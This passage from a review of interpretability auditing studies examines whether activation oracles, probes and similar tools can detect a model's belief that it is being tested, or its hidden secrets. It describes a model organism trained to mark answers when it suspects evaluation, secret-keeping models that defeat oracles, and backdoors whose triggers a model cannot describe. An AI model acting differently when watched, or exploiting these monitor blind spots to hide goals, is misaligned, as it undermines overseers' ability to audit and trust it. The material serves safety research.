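The study's examples support this objection. The judge counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, and did the same when a question was described as "GPQA-style" (SWE-bench and GPQA are well-known benchmarks). A model could recognize these formats without believing it is being tested, just as a student working through old exam papers at home recognizes the format without believing that an exam is under way.

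The steering result is harder to explain by formatting, because the steering vector came from a statement that the model was in a test. But the researchers themselves had added that information to the activations, so the result shows that an NLA can report the idea of a test when it is present, not that the idea was there beforehand.

Simpler tools leave the same ambiguity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate tests from real use. At the best layer, a random test scored higher than a random real conversation more than 70% of the time in every model. This held even for base models, which haven't yet been trained as assistants. A base model could represent differences between the two kinds of text without any belief about its own situation. A control with a random probe makes it unlikely that just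 any classifier would have worked, but it doesn't show whether the probes detected a belief about being tested or only recognition of a format.

The distinction may not matter if a familiar format alone can change the model's behavior. Donnelly and colleagues cite studies in which steering a model's awareness of tests changed its safety-relevant behavior, and another study in which adding or removing written remarks about testing had little effect. An auditor would need to measure this in the model being audited.

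### A model that marks its suspicions

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism that provides a label for each response. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most discussion of tests and the symbol from the model's reasoning.

The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in 14.8% of answers to WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the MMLU rate fell to 0.1%. The questions were unchanged, so the symbol doesn't depend on format alone, but it does depend on exam-like cues. It tended to appear on prompts the original model had described as test questions, but not on those where that model had suspected someone of testing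 its behavior.

The researchers then tested whether tools built for the original model could predict the symbol from activations computed before it appeared. They asked an activation oracle whether the model believed it was being evaluated or deployed. For comparison, they tried linear probes and the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words by approximating the model's later layers. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

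| Best version of each tool | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |
| Linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |

BBH is a set of reasoning problems, and the last two datasets were designed for studying evaluation awareness. No tool was reliable on all four datasets. The BBH scores are hard to interpret because the first word of the prompt alone predicts the symbol with a score of 0.973. The oracle's median is inflated because the researchers chose its best version using the same data. When they selected a model without oracle training the same way, it reached 0.580, so the training added little.

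They tried 11 positions in the text, so a single bad choice is unlikely to have caused the low scores. Steering the model along one probe direction raised the symbol's rate on a set of harmful requests from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. Yet the same direction had a median score of only 0.485 as a predictor of the symbol. Evidently, a direction can strongly affect a behavior and still be useless for predicting when that behavior will occur.

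The study covers one model organism and didn't test NLAs. The model was also trained to produce the symbol, and this habit may differ from suspicion in a model without that training. Still, a tool that can't predict an openly displayed sign of suspicion is unlikely to be dependable when the model shows no sign.

### Oracles that learn not to report

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle works worse when it trains on activations from the model under investigation. They trained 20 copies of Qwen3-8B to each keep one of five words secret ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"). Some copies gave helpful hints about their word, and others refused to discuss it. The researchers then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations, plus one on the original model's.

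For the copies that gave hints and trained only on the word game, the results were:

| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on the "leaf" model was bad at finding "leaf" but often found other words. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the "leaf" oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. Every oracle had more difficulty with the copies that refused to discuss their word, and the differences were smaller for those copies.

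Information about the secret word had reached the oracles. A linear probe on an oracle's own activations could identify the word far more often than chance, although the oracle didn't name it. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 restored much of the right word's probability. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that training changes how the oracle turns the information into an answer.

They don't identify the exact mechanism. Plausibly, the oracle learned to ignore the secret because it was present in all the training activations but almost never belonged in the answer. NLAs could have a similar weakness, because a concept present in every activation doesn't help the reconstructor distinguish one activation from another. But this failure isn't inevitable. The NLA in the reward-model auditing game started as a copy of the altered model and did report that model's secret.

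If the result holds more widely, auditors should prefer an oracle trained on a version of the model from before it could have acquired the trait. An auditor who has only the finished model can't do this. The study covers one base model and five words, so it's unclear how common such blind spots are.

### How sure is the oracle?

Confidence scores could help auditors if high scores went to correct answers. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested five ways of scoring confidence on four oracles. They tested each method on each oracle with 6,000 samples, which combined 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the audited model and three wordings of the question.

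The simplest method was to ask the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another was to ask the same question 20 times, with some randomness, and count how often the most common answer came up. With forced choice, the researchers compared the probabilities that the oracle gave to the 20 candidate words. The last three columns show how often a random correct answer got a higher confidence than a random wrong one, where guessing would score 0.5.

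| Oracle for | Correct, free answer | Correct, forced choice | Stated number | Agreement of 20 answers | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.516 | 0.829 | 0.940 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.404 | 0.851 | 0.936 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.500 | 0.724 | 0.922 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.531 | 0.887 | 0.959 |

The oracles' stated confidence scores were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, although more than three-quarters of its answers were wrong. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher scores on average when it was wrong. Agreement was much more informative. In one example where the secret word was "blue", the oracle gave both a right and a wrong answer a score of 100%, but agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

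A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Tuning the agreement score on five secret words with known answers was enough to make it reasonably well calibrated on the other words. Forced choice separated right from wrong answers best, but it requires a list of candidates that includes the truth. An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list and no labeled examples for tuning. Torrielli and colleagues recommend using agreement or the answer's probability to decide which answers to check first.

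That works for secret words because someone can eventually check them. Agreement has a further weakness for claims about beliefs, because an oracle that judged only whether the prompt looked like a test would probably give the same answer all 20 times, whether or not the model suspected one.

### When the tool reports nothing

A tool's answers can omit information that the tool has. When none of an oracle's 20 free answers named the secret word, forced choice still identified it about one time in four, compared with one in 20 for guessing. The choice of layer can matter even more. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle was right 41% of the time with activations from three-quarters of the way through the model, but 6% with activations from the middle.

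A tool's silence is more reassuring the more often the tool detects real problems. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden goal, and the tool raises a false alarm for 4% of models without it. If the tool detects the goal 94% of the time, silence lowers the chance to about 0.7%. If it detects the goal 35% of the time, silence lowers the chance only to about 7%. Bersia and Gaintseva measured these detection rates for secret words with the best and worst kinds of oracle. Nobody knows the detection rate for a goal that a model acquired without anyone planting it.

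Auditors can at least check whether a tool detects something they have planted. They could steer the model toward suspecting that it is being tested, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, and run the tool on the same transcript. If the tool still reports no suspicion, its original failure to report any is not evidence that there was none. A tool that detects the planted suspicion may still miss a natural one that is weaker or at another layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information can't be put into words. A model with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off, may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can find it in the activations.

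Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators who have read that NLAs reveal a model's "true thoughts" will treat the lack of an incriminating description as exoneration. The evidence supports only the claim that a particular tool, at particular layers and positions, didn't report a state that it detects at a known rate when someone plants it.
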